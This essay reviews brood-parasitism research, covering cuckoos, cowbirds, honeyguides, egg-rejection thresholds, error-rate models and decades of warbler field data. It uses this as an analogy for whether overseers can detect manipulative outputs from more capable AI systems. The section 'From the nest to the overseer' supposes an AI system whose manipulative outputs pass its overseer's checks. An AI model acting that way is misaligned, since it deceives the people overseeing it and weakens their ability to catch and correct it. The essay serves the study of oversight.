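# Can weaker principals detect exploitation by more capable agents? Evidence from brood parasitism

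## What is brood parasitism, and what has it to do with overseeing AI?

In brood parasitism, an animal leaves its eggs or young for another animal, the host, to raise. According to Preston (2026), in *These animal mothers expect other species to raise their young*, about 1 percent of bird species do this, as do a catfish and various bees, wasps and beetles. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* that brood parasitism arose independently in seven bird lineages.

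One of the best-known cases is the common cuckoo and the reed warbler, a small songbird that nests in reed beds. Davies (1999) describes it in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. The female cuckoo arrives in the late afternoon, while the warblers are still laying their clutch. She takes one of their eggs, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, all in under ten seconds. Her egg needs a day less incubation than the warblers' eggs, so it hatches first. Within hours the cuckoo chick, still naked and blind, pushes all the other eggs and hatchlings out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves, although it grows to six times their weight. A female cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season, usually each in a different nest.

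Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*, later timed the visit more exactly by filming nests of the Oriental reed warbler, a related host, in north-eastern China. Cuckoos took about five seconds when the nest held eggs and about eight when it was empty, apparently because biting on something helps them lay. They were also quicker when a warbler was present. Birds that raise their own young take 20 to 105 minutes to lay an egg.

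The cuckoo's hurry makes sense, because hosts attack cuckoos and occasionally kill them. Its timing also closely fits the checks its host makes. When Davies and a colleague put model eggs into reed warbler nests, the warblers threw out even well-matched eggs that appeared before they had begun their own clutch. They also rejected more of the eggs added at dawn, when warblers lay, than of those added in the afternoon, when they are more often away.

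### How much a parasite costs its host

A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood. Other parasites take less. The brown-headed cowbird of North America lays in the nests of many songbirds, and its chick usually grows up beside the host's own young. Cox, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Declining Brown-Headed Cowbird (Molothrus ater) Populations Are Associated with Landscape-Specific Reductions*, went through 20 years of nest records from Missouri. Indigo buntings whose nests succeeded raised 2.79 young of their own on average without a cowbird and 1.47 with one, and the figures for flycatchers and cardinals were much alike. Those averages leave out the nests that failed, and nests with cowbirds failed more often: 14 percent of them survived from laying to fledging, against 26 percent of the others. So the real loss is probably more than half. (These are records and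 not an experiment, and some of the gap may come from cowbirds and predators favouring the same patchy woodland.)

A cowbird chick leaves the host's chicks alive. Kilner, Madden and Hauber (2004), in *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, found that the host parents bring more food when their own chicks are in the nest, and that the cowbird grows faster with them than it would alone.

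Honeyguides, which parasitise hole-nesting birds in Africa and Asia, are at least as destructive as cuckoos. The female greater honeyguide punctures the host's eggs when she lays her own, but Spottiswoode and Koorevaar (2011), in *A stab in the dark*, found that at least one host egg escaped puncturing in about half of the parasitised bee-eater nests they studied in Zambia. The honeyguide chick kills any host chicks that hatch by biting them with the hooks at the tip of its bill. One to five minutes of biting is enough to kill a newly hatched bee-eater. In one of the study's films, a bee-eater parent tries to feed the honeyguide chick while it is attacking the parent's own chick.

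At the far end of the range, the host can even benefit. Canestrari, Bolopo and colleagues reported in *From Parasitism to Mutualism* that this can happen to carrion crows in Spain, because predators take fewer of the nests that contain a great spotted cuckoo. The word "parasite" is therefore a poor guide to how much the bird harms its host, which depends on the species and, for the crows, on how many predators there are.

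### Where a host can defend itself

A host has a chance to stop the fraud at the adult stage, at the egg stage and at the chick stage.

Hosts can keep adult parasites away from the nest. Reed warblers attack cuckoos that come close but mob hawks only from a safe distance. Davies notes that they stop attacking cuckoos once the warblers' young have left the nest and a cuckoo can no longer hurt them. This looks like a defence against cuckoos specifically, rather than a general dislike of large birds.

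At the egg stage, the host can grasp the foreign egg and drop it outside, puncture it, bury it in the nest lining or abandon the nest. Li and colleagues call egg rejection the most common and most important defence, and note that the host has not yet put much work into the brood at this stage. Most of the experiments concern eggs, partly because an egg is easy to imitate and a researcher can see the next day whether it is gone.

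Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, points out that hosts that throw out very good imitations of their own eggs typically still feed a parasite chick that looks nothing like their own. There are exceptions, including some Australian hosts that pick up living parasite chicks and remove them.

An early defence is generally worth more than a late one, according to *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, a study of how hosts recognise adult parasites. The defences also affect one another. If a pair of warblers drives off most of the cuckoos that approach, few of the odd-looking eggs in their nest will be cuckoos' eggs, so the pair has less reason to reject them.

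### Two errors and one threshold

It is hard for a bird to pick out an egg that is not its own because its own eggs vary, with some a little darker or more spotted than others. In many species, the parasite's egg has evolved to look like one of them. The two sets therefore overlap in appearance, and some eggs could belong to either.

Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, treat this as a problem in signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. They build on Reeve's 1989 model of how animals recognise their own kind. The host has a template of what its own eggs look like. Most of its own eggs differ from the template a little, and most parasitic eggs differ more. The host behaves as if it had set a limit, called the acceptance threshold, on how much an egg may differ. It rejects eggs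 that exceed the limit and keeps the rest.

Wherever the two sets overlap, no position of the line gets every egg right. If the host keeps a parasite's egg, it makes an acceptance error. If it throws out its own egg, it makes a rejection error. A stricter threshold produces fewer acceptance errors and more rejection errors, and a more permissive one does the reverse. Statisticians will recognise these as Type II and Type I errors, and Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, use those names. (Readers who go to the literature should beware of "recognition error". Davies uses it for a host that rejects its own egg, Ruiz-Raya and Soler for one that accepts a parasite's.)

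Where a warbler should draw the line between accepting and rejecting an egg depends partly on the base rate, which here is the parasitism rate, the share of nests that contain a parasite's egg. Suppose that in ten nests out of every hundred, one of the warbler's own eggs is unusually dark, and that a cuckoo's egg looks exactly like a dark warbler egg. In a marsh where cuckoos reach one nest in a hundred, every hundred nests hold about eleven dark eggs, and ten of them are the warblers' own. A warbler that throws out dark eggs there is nearly always making a mistake. If cuckoos reach fifty nests in a hundred, there are about sixty dark eggs and fifty of them are cuckoos' eggs, so throwing out dark eggs is usually right, even though the warbler is no better at telling the eggs apart.

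Real parasitism rates vary about this widely. Davies gives 6 percent for reed warblers across Britain, while Wang and colleagues cite yearly rates between 34 and 66 percent for Oriental reed warblers at one Chinese reserve.

The harm done by each kind of error also matters. A warbler that mistakenly rejects one of its own eggs usually has others left, but one that accepts a cuckoo egg loses its whole brood. Rejecting suspicious eggs can therefore help a host even when it is wrong more often than right, if the rare mistake it prevents is harmful enough. A host that loses only part of its brood to a cowbird has less reason to be strict. Davies and colleagues calculated the parasitism rate above which rejecting a well-matched egg benefits a reed warbler.

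So far the amount of overlap has been treated as fixed, but it can change. Dixit and colleagues swapped eggs between nests of four host species in Zambia. One of them, the zitting cisticola, lays eggs of distinct types, such as blue or white, speckled or blotched. In 90 trials these birds threw out an egg of their own only once, and they accepted the foreign egg in 40 percent of trials, against roughly half in the other species. They made both errors less often than the other species, which moving a threshold can't achieve. That takes eggs that are easier to tell apart or a better way of comparing them.

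### From the nest to the overseer

In economics, an agent does work on behalf of a principal. A principal who can't judge the work has a problem, which gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. With AI systems, the judge is often an overseer, a person (perhaps with tools) who checks the system's work for the principal. If the system is better at the task than the overseer, the overseer may be unable to redo the work and have to judge it by how the output looks. This can mislead the overseer, because honest work can look odd and manipulative work can look fine.

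The question is whether an overseer in that position can detect exploitation, meaning that the system takes resources or steers decisions for ends that the exploited party would not accept if it saw what was happening. Brood parasites and their hosts offer a large body of evidence on a problem with the same outline. The parts correspond roughly like this:

| In the nest | In the oversight of AI |
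|---|---|
| Host | Overseer |
| Host's own egg | Honest output |
| Parasite's egg | Manipulative output |
| Template of the host's own eggs | Overseer's standard of what honest work looks like |
| Acceptance error: the host keeps the parasite's egg | The overseer lets a manipulative output through |
| Rejection error: the host throws out its own egg | The overseer throws out an honest output |
| Parasitism rate | Share of outputs that are manipulative |

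A cuckoo is "more capable" than a warbler only in the narrow sense that it is good at getting an egg past the warbler's check. Nobody supposes it is cleverer in general, but this ability is what matters to the host, and it would be what matters to an overseer too.

Nest experiments are also useful evidence because a biologist who puts a painted egg into a nest knows which egg is foreign, and can count how often hosts accept it and how often they reject their own eggs. In ordinary oversight, nobody has the correct answers to check against, so when an overseer wrongly accepts something and nobody notices, the error is not recorded.

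The analogy is imperfect. One important difference is that a warbler gets nothing from a cuckoo, while people use AI systems to do work they want done.

Rachael Brown, a philosopher of science at the Australian National University, and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, have already made a similar comparison for an older technology. They argued in a 2025 article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* that smartphones can act as parasites on their users. Their summary for general readers, Scroll.in's *The high tech parasites feeding off human hosts*, uses the biological definition of a parasite as something that benefits from a close relationship with a host while harming it. On their account, phones began as a mutualism, a relationship in which both sides gain, but this changed as popular apps came to serve the interests of the companies behind them and their advertisers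 more than those of users.

They take their model for putting this right from fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Cleaner wrasse there eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish, but sometimes cheat by nipping them. The larger fish may then chase the wrasse away or stop visiting. Brown draws the general lesson in ANU's *Smartphones* (2025) that what matters is "an ability to detect exploitation when it occurs, and the capacity to respond". She and Brooks think that phone users are badly placed to do either. The companies don't advertise how their apps hold attention, and a user who does notice still needs the phone for banking and government services. They conclude that individual choice won't be enough and that the law will have to limit what apps may do.

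This is an argument from analogy, and the summary has no figures on how often users notice that an app is working against them. The smartphone is also more like the wrasse than the cuckoo, since the wrasse's client gets something worth having. Brown extends the worry to AI in ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, but says only that it is hard to know whether such tools make people dumber or free them to think about other things.

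The distinction between detecting and responding also applies to birds. Davies notes that some cowbird hosts have bills too small to eject the parasite's thick-shelled egg, so they can only abandon the nest or accept the egg. Such a host may keep an egg it has recognised as foreign. Ruiz-Raya and Soler criticise most experiments for measuring recognition by counting rejected eggs, which doesn't distinguish a host that noticed the egg and did nothing from one that never noticed it.

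## When does it pay to reject a suspicious egg?

A reed warbler that has noticed an odd egg in its nest can lose young whether it throws the egg out or keeps it. Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik worked out in 1996 which choice is better on average, and Davies explains the calculation in his review. They compared how many of its own eggs a pair has left, with a fair chance of becoming young, after it accepts or rejects. Warblers don't do this calculation themselves, but pairs whose habits leave them with more eggs should have more descendants. Over many generations, the population's habits should therefore come close to those that leave the most eggs, if nothing else interferes.

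### The reed warbler's sums

The average clutch has four eggs. A pair that accepts every egg keeps all four of its own unless a cuckoo has laid in the nest, in which case it loses them all.

A parasitised nest holds three warbler eggs and one cuckoo egg that looks much like them. Warblers that reject an egg pick the wrong one 30 percent of the time, in which case the cuckoo hatches anyway and the pair gets nothing. The other 70 percent of the time, they remove the cuckoo's egg but crack half an egg of their own on average, which leaves them 2.5 eggs. Rejecting therefore leaves them an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs.

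A clean nest has no cuckoo egg, so any rejection is a mistake. Davies and his colleagues assume that a rejecting pair makes this mistake in the same 30 percent of cases, and they estimate from observation that each mistake loses the pair 1.2 eggs. The pair therefore keeps an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 eggs, which Davies gives as 3.6.

| | Clean nest | Nest with a cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
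| Reject the odd egg | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If a warbler knew which kind of nest it had, the choice would be easy. It doesn't know, so the parasitism rate has to decide. Call that rate p. In a clean nest, rejecting costs C = 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 eggs. In a parasitised nest it gains B = 1.75 eggs. Over many nests, rejecting pays when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, and the two policies break even at

p* = C / (C + B) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.75) = 0.19.

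A pair does better to accept odd-looking eggs where cuckoos parasitise fewer than 19 percent of nests, and to reject them where the rate is higher. The threshold is well below one half because a pair gains more than four times as much by rejecting in the average parasitised nest as it loses by rejecting in the average clean one.

The 19 percent figure is imprecise. Using the unrounded clean-nest payoff of 3.64 gives a break-even rate of 17 percent, and the 1996 paper gives a range of 19 to 41 percent. The break-even rate depends heavily on how often a warbler picks the wrong egg. If that happened in 10 percent of cases instead of 30, and nothing else changed, the rate would drop to about 5 percent. An error rate of nearly 60 percent would raise it to 41 percent.

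British reed warblers behave roughly as the calculations predict. Cuckoos parasitise about 6 percent of their nests across the country, and the warblers accept 97 percent of well-matched model eggs and 81 percent of real cuckoo eggs. But this is fairly weak support, since warblers that couldn't see the difference would accept them too. It would be better evidence if the same birds changed their response as the risk of parasitism changed.

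The most questionable input is the 30 percent figure for unparasitized nests, which Davies says is an assumption. The figure describes birds that are already rejecting something and have a foreign egg in the nest. A warbler with only its own four eggs may have much less reason to reject any.

### Mistakes and breakages

A host that rejects eggs can lose its own in two ways. In a rejection error, it mistakes one of its own eggs for a foreign one and removes it. In breakage, it identifies the foreign egg correctly but damages its own eggs while removing it. These two kinds of loss have quite different effects on whether rejection is worthwhile.

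If warblers never broke any eggs, they would save 3 eggs from each successful rejection instead of 2.5, B would be 2.1, and the break-even parasitism rate would fall only from 19 to 16 percent. If they broke eggs as before but never mistook their own for a cuckoo's, they would lose no eggs to rejection in clean nests. C would then be zero, and rejection would be the better policy at any parasitism rate, because saving 2.5 eggs is better than saving none. For a host that loses everything to the parasite, breakage makes rejection less rewarding, but only mistakes in clean nests can make acceptance the better policy.

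Breakage also seems to be uncommon, at least in a host with a strong bill. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, studied great reed warblers, a larger relative of the reed warbler, on a river near Nagano, Japan. One of the host's eggs disappeared along with the foreign egg in only two of 57 successful ejections of cuckoo and model eggs. In another seven attempts, an egg broke and the birds abandoned the nest. Birds that lost a clutch could usually nest again. At least 80 percent of females that lost or deserted a clutch built another nest, and the new clutch was only about half an egg smaller.

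Cowbird hosts, unlike most cuckoo hosts, usually raise some of their own young alongside the parasite. Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues, in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, account for this with a term c, the share of its own young that a host can still raise with the parasite in the nest. For cuckoo hosts, c is normally zero. Suppose a cowbird removes one egg from a clutch of four, and c is one half. Accepting the cowbird's egg leaves the host the equivalent of 1.5 of its own eggs. If removing the cowbird's egg means smashing two of the remaining three, the host is left with only one, so it does better to accept, however common cowbirds are. Rejection errors also matter more for this host, because with c at one half, the parasitism rate must be twice as high as with a cuckoo to justify the same number of errors.

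### How many mistakes can a host afford?

Nobody had a good measurement of how often reed warblers err in unparasitised nests, so *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (Lindholm, 1999) took the parasitism rate as given and solved for the error rate at which accepting and rejecting a suspicious egg are equally good for the host.

Let x be the clutch size. A pair that accepts everything can expect (1 − p)x eggs. A pair that tries to reject catches a cuckoo's egg with probability r, and is then left with x − 1 − b eggs: the cuckoo took one when she laid, and the pair breaks b on average. If it misses the cuckoo's egg, it gets nothing. In a clean nest it throws out one of its own with probability e, so it keeps x − e on average. Its total is

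p × r × (x − 1 − b) + (1 − p)(x − e).

Setting this equal to (1 − p)x gives the tolerable error rate:

e = p × r × (x − 1 − b) / (1 − p).

For reed warblers at Wicken Fen, the English marsh where most of the model-egg experiments took place, Lindholm uses r = 0.19 and b = 0.3. With a clutch of four and parasitism at 1 percent, e is 0.0052, so a warbler that throws out one of its own eggs in more than about one in 190 unparasitized nests would do better to accept every egg. At the 9 percent parasitism that Lindholm reports for Wicken Fen, the limit rises to about 5 percent of unparasitized nests.

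Lotem and his colleagues had done a similar sum four years earlier for great reed warblers. They assumed that a bird is equally likely to err in clean and parasitised nests, and that whenever it doesn't err it gets rid of the cuckoo's egg. They also treated deserting a nest as no worse than ejecting an egg, which flatters rejection and so makes it harder to show that acceptance can pay. Their condition, rearranged, is e = p(x − 1) / (1 + p(x − 2)). For a clutch of four, the two equations give these limits:

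| Parasitism rate | Tolerable error rate, Lindholm | Tolerable error rate, Lotem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 20% | 13% | 43% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from r, the share of cuckoo eggs a host catches. Lindholm's warbler catches only 19 percent, so trying to reject them brings it little benefit and is worthwhile only if it does little harm. In Lotem's model, a bird with a low error rate catches nearly all of them. If a host that misses most cuckoo eggs tries harder by throwing out more eggs, without getting better at telling which ones to remove, it may only lose more of its own.

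Davies's calculation is the same as Lindholm's but with different inputs. If r is 0.7, b is 0.5 and the pair loses 0.36 eggs per unparasitized nest, Lindholm's equation gives a break-even point of 17 percent parasitism, as do the unrounded payoffs.

These formulas need a parasitism rate, and the rate varies between places and years. Cuckoos parasitized 20, 21 and 8 percent of the nests at the Nagano site in three successive years, but thirty years earlier there had been none. In some other parts of Japan, great reed warblers met cuckoos rarely or never. If a bird's strictness is inherited, the relevant rate is the average over all the places and years in which its ancestors bred, which Lotem and his colleagues think is more like 1 to 6 percent. At 6 percent, with a clutch of five, a bird that errs in more than about a fifth of nests should accept a suspicious egg. A bird that can judge the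 danger where it is nesting can use the local rate instead.

### Where to put the threshold

So far the choice has been between accepting every egg and rejecting whichever looks odd, but real hosts can be strict or lenient by degrees. Reeve's 1989 model covers this. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), which Reeve co-wrote, restates it. The best threshold for rejection gives the highest expected payoff once both kinds of error are counted. It depends on how often the animal meets things it should accept and things it should reject, what it gains or loses by accepting or rejecting each, and how those gains and losses combine.

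Reeve wrote six versions of the model for different situations. In one, a female looking for a single mate can reject a doubtful male and wait for a better one. In another, a guard at a nest entrance must judge each arrival. A host judging the eggs in its clutch is more like the guard.

The best position for the threshold follows from comparing one egg's expected benefit and cost. Take an egg that differs from the host's template by an amount d. Let g(d) be how common that amount of difference is among parasites' eggs, and h(d) how common it is among the host's own. Let q be the share of all eggs that are parasitic, G the gain from removing a parasite's egg, and L the loss from removing one's own. Throwing the egg out pays if

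g(d) / h(d) > (1 − q)L / (qG).

The left side measures how much more typical the egg is of a parasite than of the host. The right side is the value this measure must exceed before the host should reject the egg. If a larger difference, d, always makes a foreign egg more likely, the host should reject any egg for which d is above a single threshold.

Suppose cuckoos parasitize 20 percent of the nests in a marsh and each nest holds four eggs. Then 100 nests hold 20 cuckoo eggs and 380 warbler eggs. Suppose also that removing a cuckoo egg helps the warbler three times as much as losing one of its own eggs by mistake hurts it. The warbler should then reject an egg only if eggs that look like it are at least about six times as common among cuckoo eggs as among warbler eggs. With 2 percent parasitism, the required ratio is about 66. If cuckoo eggs are such good copies that none reaches the required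 ratio, the warbler does best to accept every egg, even one it has good reason to suspect.

The same inequality shows how each quantity moves the threshold. The host should reject on weaker evidence when parasitism is more common, or when the parasite is more destructive, because removing its egg then saves more. It should require stronger evidence when its own eggs are harder to replace, or when it tends to break them while ejecting, because breakage reduces G. The direction of each shift does not depend on the exact shape of the two distributions, which field biologists seldom know.

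Mimicry and the variability of the host's own eggs, by contrast, change the distributions themselves. Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem studied both in a 1999 signal detection model, built in three stages. The host first behaves as though evolution had fitted it to the appearance of its own eggs, then can misperceive eggs, and finally has to learn what its own eggs look like. According to Lotem's summary in *Publications with abstracts*, the model predicts more rejection as parasitism increases and as mimicry gets worse. A female should learn from the first egg she lays, before a parasite can get to the nest, if the parasite's egg is a poor copy or her own eggs vary little, but should keep learning for longer if the copy is good and her own eggs are fairly variable.

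A less obvious prediction is that hosts should throw out their own eggs by mistake mostly when mimicry is intermediate. If the parasite's eggs look nothing like the host's, the host can set a threshold that rejects all of them and none of its own. If they are almost perfect copies, a threshold strict enough to catch them would also reject too many of the host's own eggs, so the host shouldn't reject any. In between, catching some parasites is worth losing a few of its own eggs. So when a host makes no rejection errors, the parasite's eggs may be very easy for it to recognize, or so hard that it has stopped rejecting eggs.

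Scharf and colleagues went through 361 papers that cite Reeve's model and found 45 that had drawn a testable prediction from it. The results matched the prediction in about 80 percent of those, contradicted it in 9 percent, and partly matched it in the rest. That is a good record, though it is a count of papers and not a formal meta-analysis. The wider literature they surveyed is mostly about ants, bees and wasps telling nest-mates from strangers. In some of the failures, one kind of error went up without the other coming down. Paper wasps whose colony contained a parasitic wasp made more errors of both kinds, which moving a threshold can't produce. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may interfere with the wasps' ability to recognise intruders, a possibility Reeve's model leaves out.

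Whether a host rejects an egg may depend on the direction in which the egg's colour differs from its own eggs, as well as on the size of the difference. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe experiments in which thrushes in Europe and North America received model eggs ranging from blue-green to brown. The birds tended to reject browner eggs, but did not respond in the same way to eggs that differed as much from their own in the blue-green direction. Great reed warblers, redstarts and a South American mockingbird show a similar bias. Such a host might accept a parasite's bluish egg that is a poor match, yet reject a brownish one that is closer to its own.

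More generally, Holen and Sherratt (2021), in *Coping with Danger and Deception*, report that critics have found the standard signal detection model too simple, and some of its predictions wrong, because it maximises the payoff from each encounter separately. This could matter in a nest, where the eggs in one clutch are not separate encounters. Once a warbler has removed the cuckoo's egg, it has less reason to suspect the remaining eggs. A pair that loses its clutch early can also often lay another. These complications probably don't change the directions of the effects above, but they are a reason to treat a calculated threshold as approximate.

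### How often do hosts throw out their own eggs?

All of these models require hosts to sometimes reject their own eggs by mistake in unparasitized nests. Losing an egg does leave hosts with fewer young. At Nagano, successful nests from which a cuckoo or a researcher had taken one host egg produced 3.0 young on average, compared with 3.9 from undisturbed ones. It is much harder to establish how often hosts reject their own eggs, because when an egg goes missing there is no record of who took it.

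Stokke and colleagues tried to estimate an upper limit on how often hosts throw out their own eggs by mistake. They marked the eggs in unparasitized nests of seven European songbird species, checked the nests daily until six days into incubation, and counted the nests that lost a single egg. They then calculated how high the parasitism rate would have to be to justify the loss, assuming the hosts had thrown out every missing egg. The ranges below depend on what proportion of each population rejects eggs.

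| Host and place | Clean nests that lost one egg | Break-even parasitism rate | Actual parasitism rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great reed warbler, Hungary | 4 of 54 | 1.9–7.7% | 59.4% |
| Great reed warbler, Spain | 6 of 86 | 1.9–7.7% | 12.1% |
| Reed warbler, Spain | 17 of 229 | 2.9–23.3% | 2.0% |
| Marsh warbler, Bulgaria | 1 of 157 | 0.2–0.7% | 28.3% |
| Olivaceous warbler, Bulgaria | 1 of 113 | 0.3–1.2% | 26.6% |
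| Corn bunting, Bulgaria | 1 of 118 | 0.2–0.9% | 14.6% |
| Chaffinch, Norway | 0 of 38 | 0% | 0% |
| Brambling, Norway | 0 of 57 | 0% | 0% |

Eggs went missing from about 7 percent of the reed warbler and great reed warbler nests, and from fewer than 1 percent of the others. In seven of the eight populations, actual parasitism was at or above the break-even rate. Stokke and colleagues conclude that rejection errors are too rare to stop most hosts from evolving egg rejection.

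Their figures probably also overstate how often hosts mistakenly reject their own eggs. Eggs get knocked out of nests, and predators sometimes take one and leave the rest. Cuckoos do this too. In earlier fieldwork that Stokke and colleagues cite, cuckoos took eggs from 12 percent of reed warbler nests without laying in them. A cuckoo may also take a host's egg and lay her own, which the host then ejects before anyone checks the nest. To the researcher, the nest looks as if it was never parasitized and lost an egg for no reason. In another study that Stokke and colleagues cite, researchers repeatedly showed reed warblers a cuckoo, which should have made the birds stricter and more prone to mistakes. The warblers defended their nests harder but did not throw out their own eggs.

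This is a serious problem for Davies's calculation. If a rejecting warbler loses one egg in 7.4 percent of unparasitized nests, instead of 1.2 eggs in 30 percent of them, C falls to 0.07 and the break-even parasitism rate falls to about 4 percent. British reed warblers are parasitized at a rate of 6 percent, so they would do better to reject suspicious eggs, contrary to Davies's result.

Lotem and his colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection. They too found few clear mistakes. One great reed warbler buried an egg of its own that was slightly darker than the others. From missing eggs and abandoned nests, they could conclude only that birds mistakenly eject eggs in fewer than 14 percent of unparasitized nests and mistakenly desert fewer than 5 percent. But they pointed out that these errors come from birds that have mostly learned what their own eggs look like. Young females,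 who accept more foreign eggs, might make many more mistakes if they tried to be strict, and nobody had found a way to make them try. Any host with a lenient threshold makes few mistakes because it is lenient, so counting them doesn't show how many it would make if it were stricter.

There is some indirect evidence that the risk is real. Eight people who did not know the purpose of the test ranked photographs of clutches by how much the eggs varied in shade. Three of the clutches contained a painted egg that the warblers had thrown out, and the other five were the most variable natural clutches. The observers ranked the three as no more variable than the five, so some warblers reject eggs for differences no greater than those found within another female's own clutch. A young bird that settled on such a narrow standard after seeing only her first egg could well throw out her third. But this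 evidence rests on people's judgments of a few photographs, and it shows only that such errors could happen, not how often they would.

The reply works best for reed warblers. Stokke and colleagues' lower limit of 2.9 percent for the Spanish birds assumes that every pair removes every cuckoo egg. British reed warblers remove 19 percent of cuckoo eggs. Using that figure in Lindholm's equation, the Spanish losses would justify acceptance at any parasitism rate up to about 15 percent, and the actual rate there is 2 percent. The upper limit of 23.3 percent is weakly supported, since it comes from a test in which 2 of 16 pairs rejected a painted egg. Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem would expect reed warblers to make mistakes, because their eggs vary a good deal within a clutch and the cuckoo's egg looks fairly similar.

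The risk of rejecting their own eggs gives marsh warblers much less reason to accept a suspicious one. Only one of their eggs went missing in 157 nests. Even if they caught only 19 percent of cuckoo eggs, that loss rate would justify acceptance only up to about 1 percent parasitism, and cuckoos parasitize 28 percent of their nests. Marsh warblers in fact reject 88 percent of poorly matched eggs. Whether rejection benefits the Norwegian finches is less clear than the zeros in the table suggest. They throw out most foreign eggs and lost none of their own in 95 nests, but a sample of that size could easily miss a true error rate of 2 or 3 percent. By Lindholm's equation, even that rate would make rejection a net loss where cuckoos almost never lay.

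## Do hosts become more suspicious when the danger rises?

A warbler that adjusts its strictness to the local danger needs some sign of how great that danger is. The most direct sign is a cuckoo at its own nest.

### A stuffed cuckoo on the nest

In experiments at Wicken Fen in 1985 and 1986, Davies and Brooke added well-matched model eggs to reed warbler nests. The warblers rejected 3 percent of the eggs when nothing else alarmed them, and 56 percent when the researchers put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest before adding the egg.

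Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report a smaller increase for the same two seasons. The warblers rejected 1 of 25 eggs when they had not seen a cuckoo and 9 of 23, or 39 percent, when they had. Neither source explains the discrepancy. Even the smaller increase is large and would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). Since the eggs looked the same in both groups, the warblers must have examined them more carefully or tolerated less difference after seeing a cuckoo.

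Cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it. Davies points out that if a cuckoo on the nest always meant a cuckoo egg in it, the warblers should have rejected an egg every time. How much the sight of a cuckoo should change a warbler's behaviour depends on how common cuckoos are. Rejection starts to benefit the warbler when the risk of parasitism passes 19 percent. At the British average of 6 percent parasitism, seeing a cuckoo would raise the risk past that threshold if the sighting were about four times as likely at a parasitised nest as at an unparasitised one. At 1 percent parasitism, it would have to be about 23 times as likely.

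This may be why seeing a cuckoo does not make warblers reject more eggs where cuckoos are rare. Lindholm repeated the experiment at Llangorse Lake in Wales, where none of 329 nests had a cuckoo egg, and at Pannel Valley, where 0.3 percent did. She placed a stuffed cuckoo in the nest cup, left it there for five minutes after the warblers responded, usually by mobbing it, and then added a model egg. These warblers were no more likely to reject the egg than warblers that had not seen a cuckoo.

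At Llangorse she then tried a stronger treatment. From the start of the breeding season, she kept a stuffed cuckoo on a perch in the reeds for several hours a day and played cuckoo calls through speakers. She also showed each pair a cuckoo at the nest. This made no difference either. One of her stuffed cuckoos had been used in the Wicken Fen experiment, so a poor specimen probably doesn't explain the result. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, because her model eggs were poor matches for the warblers' own and the Wicken Fen ones were good matches. Warblers with no experience of cuckoos may also not have known what the bird at their nest was.

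A stuffed cuckoo that sits on a nest for five minutes is also a strange substitute for a live one that leaves within seconds. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* (Øien, Moksnes and colleagues, 1999) reports on films of real cuckoos laying in 14 reed warbler nests in the Czech Republic. At ten nests, the warblers gave alarm calls during the visit, and five of those pairs later rejected the egg. At the other four, the cuckoo went unnoticed and every pair accepted the egg. This fits the stuffed-cuckoo experiment, but with so few nests the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.126).

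A larger set of films does not support the idea that seeing a cuckoo makes hosts more likely to reject its egg. In *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*, Štětková, Šulc and colleagues filmed great reed warblers continuously through laying and analysed 70 nests that received a cuckoo egg. Warblers that never saw the cuckoo lay rejected 6 of 21 eggs, and those that saw it at least once rejected 20 of 49. After allowing for the date, the year and how well the egg matched, they found no effect of seeing the cuckoo. The birds rejected more of the eggs whose background colour differed from that of their own.

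In the films described in *Fast and furious*, great reed warblers that spotted a cuckoo at the nest attacked it in 91 of 104 cases. But seeing a cuckoo doesn't seem to make them more likely to reject a cuckoo egg. The sample of 70 nests is too small to rule out a sizeable effect, since the confidence interval runs from less than half the odds of rejection to more than five times the odds. Cuckoos also parasitised 76.5 percent of nests in that area, so a warbler there has good reason to suspect an odd egg whether or not it has seen a cuckoo. That could explain why seeing one made no clear difference, but not why the birds accepted 44 of the 70 cuckoo eggs.

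### Thirty years at Wicken Fen

The best evidence that hosts adjust their suspicion to the danger comes from Wicken Fen, where cuckoos became scarce while the number of reed warblers stayed about the same. Davies reports that parasitism fell from 22 percent of nests in 1985 to between 2 and 6 percent in 1995–1997, and that the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matched model eggs fell from 75 to 25 percent. Thorogood and Davies continued the experiments until 2012.

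| | 1985–86 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitism rate | 22%, then 9% | 2–6% (1995–97) | 1% |
| Poorly matched eggs rejected | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
| Well-matched eggs rejected | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Well-matched eggs rejected after a cuckoo model | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The warblers also mobbed cuckoos less. In the 1980s, 96 percent of pairs mobbed a stuffed cuckoo at the nest, and by 2012 fewer than half mobbed a model of one. (The abstract of the 2013 paper gives somewhat different percentages for both defences, but the decline is steep in either version.)

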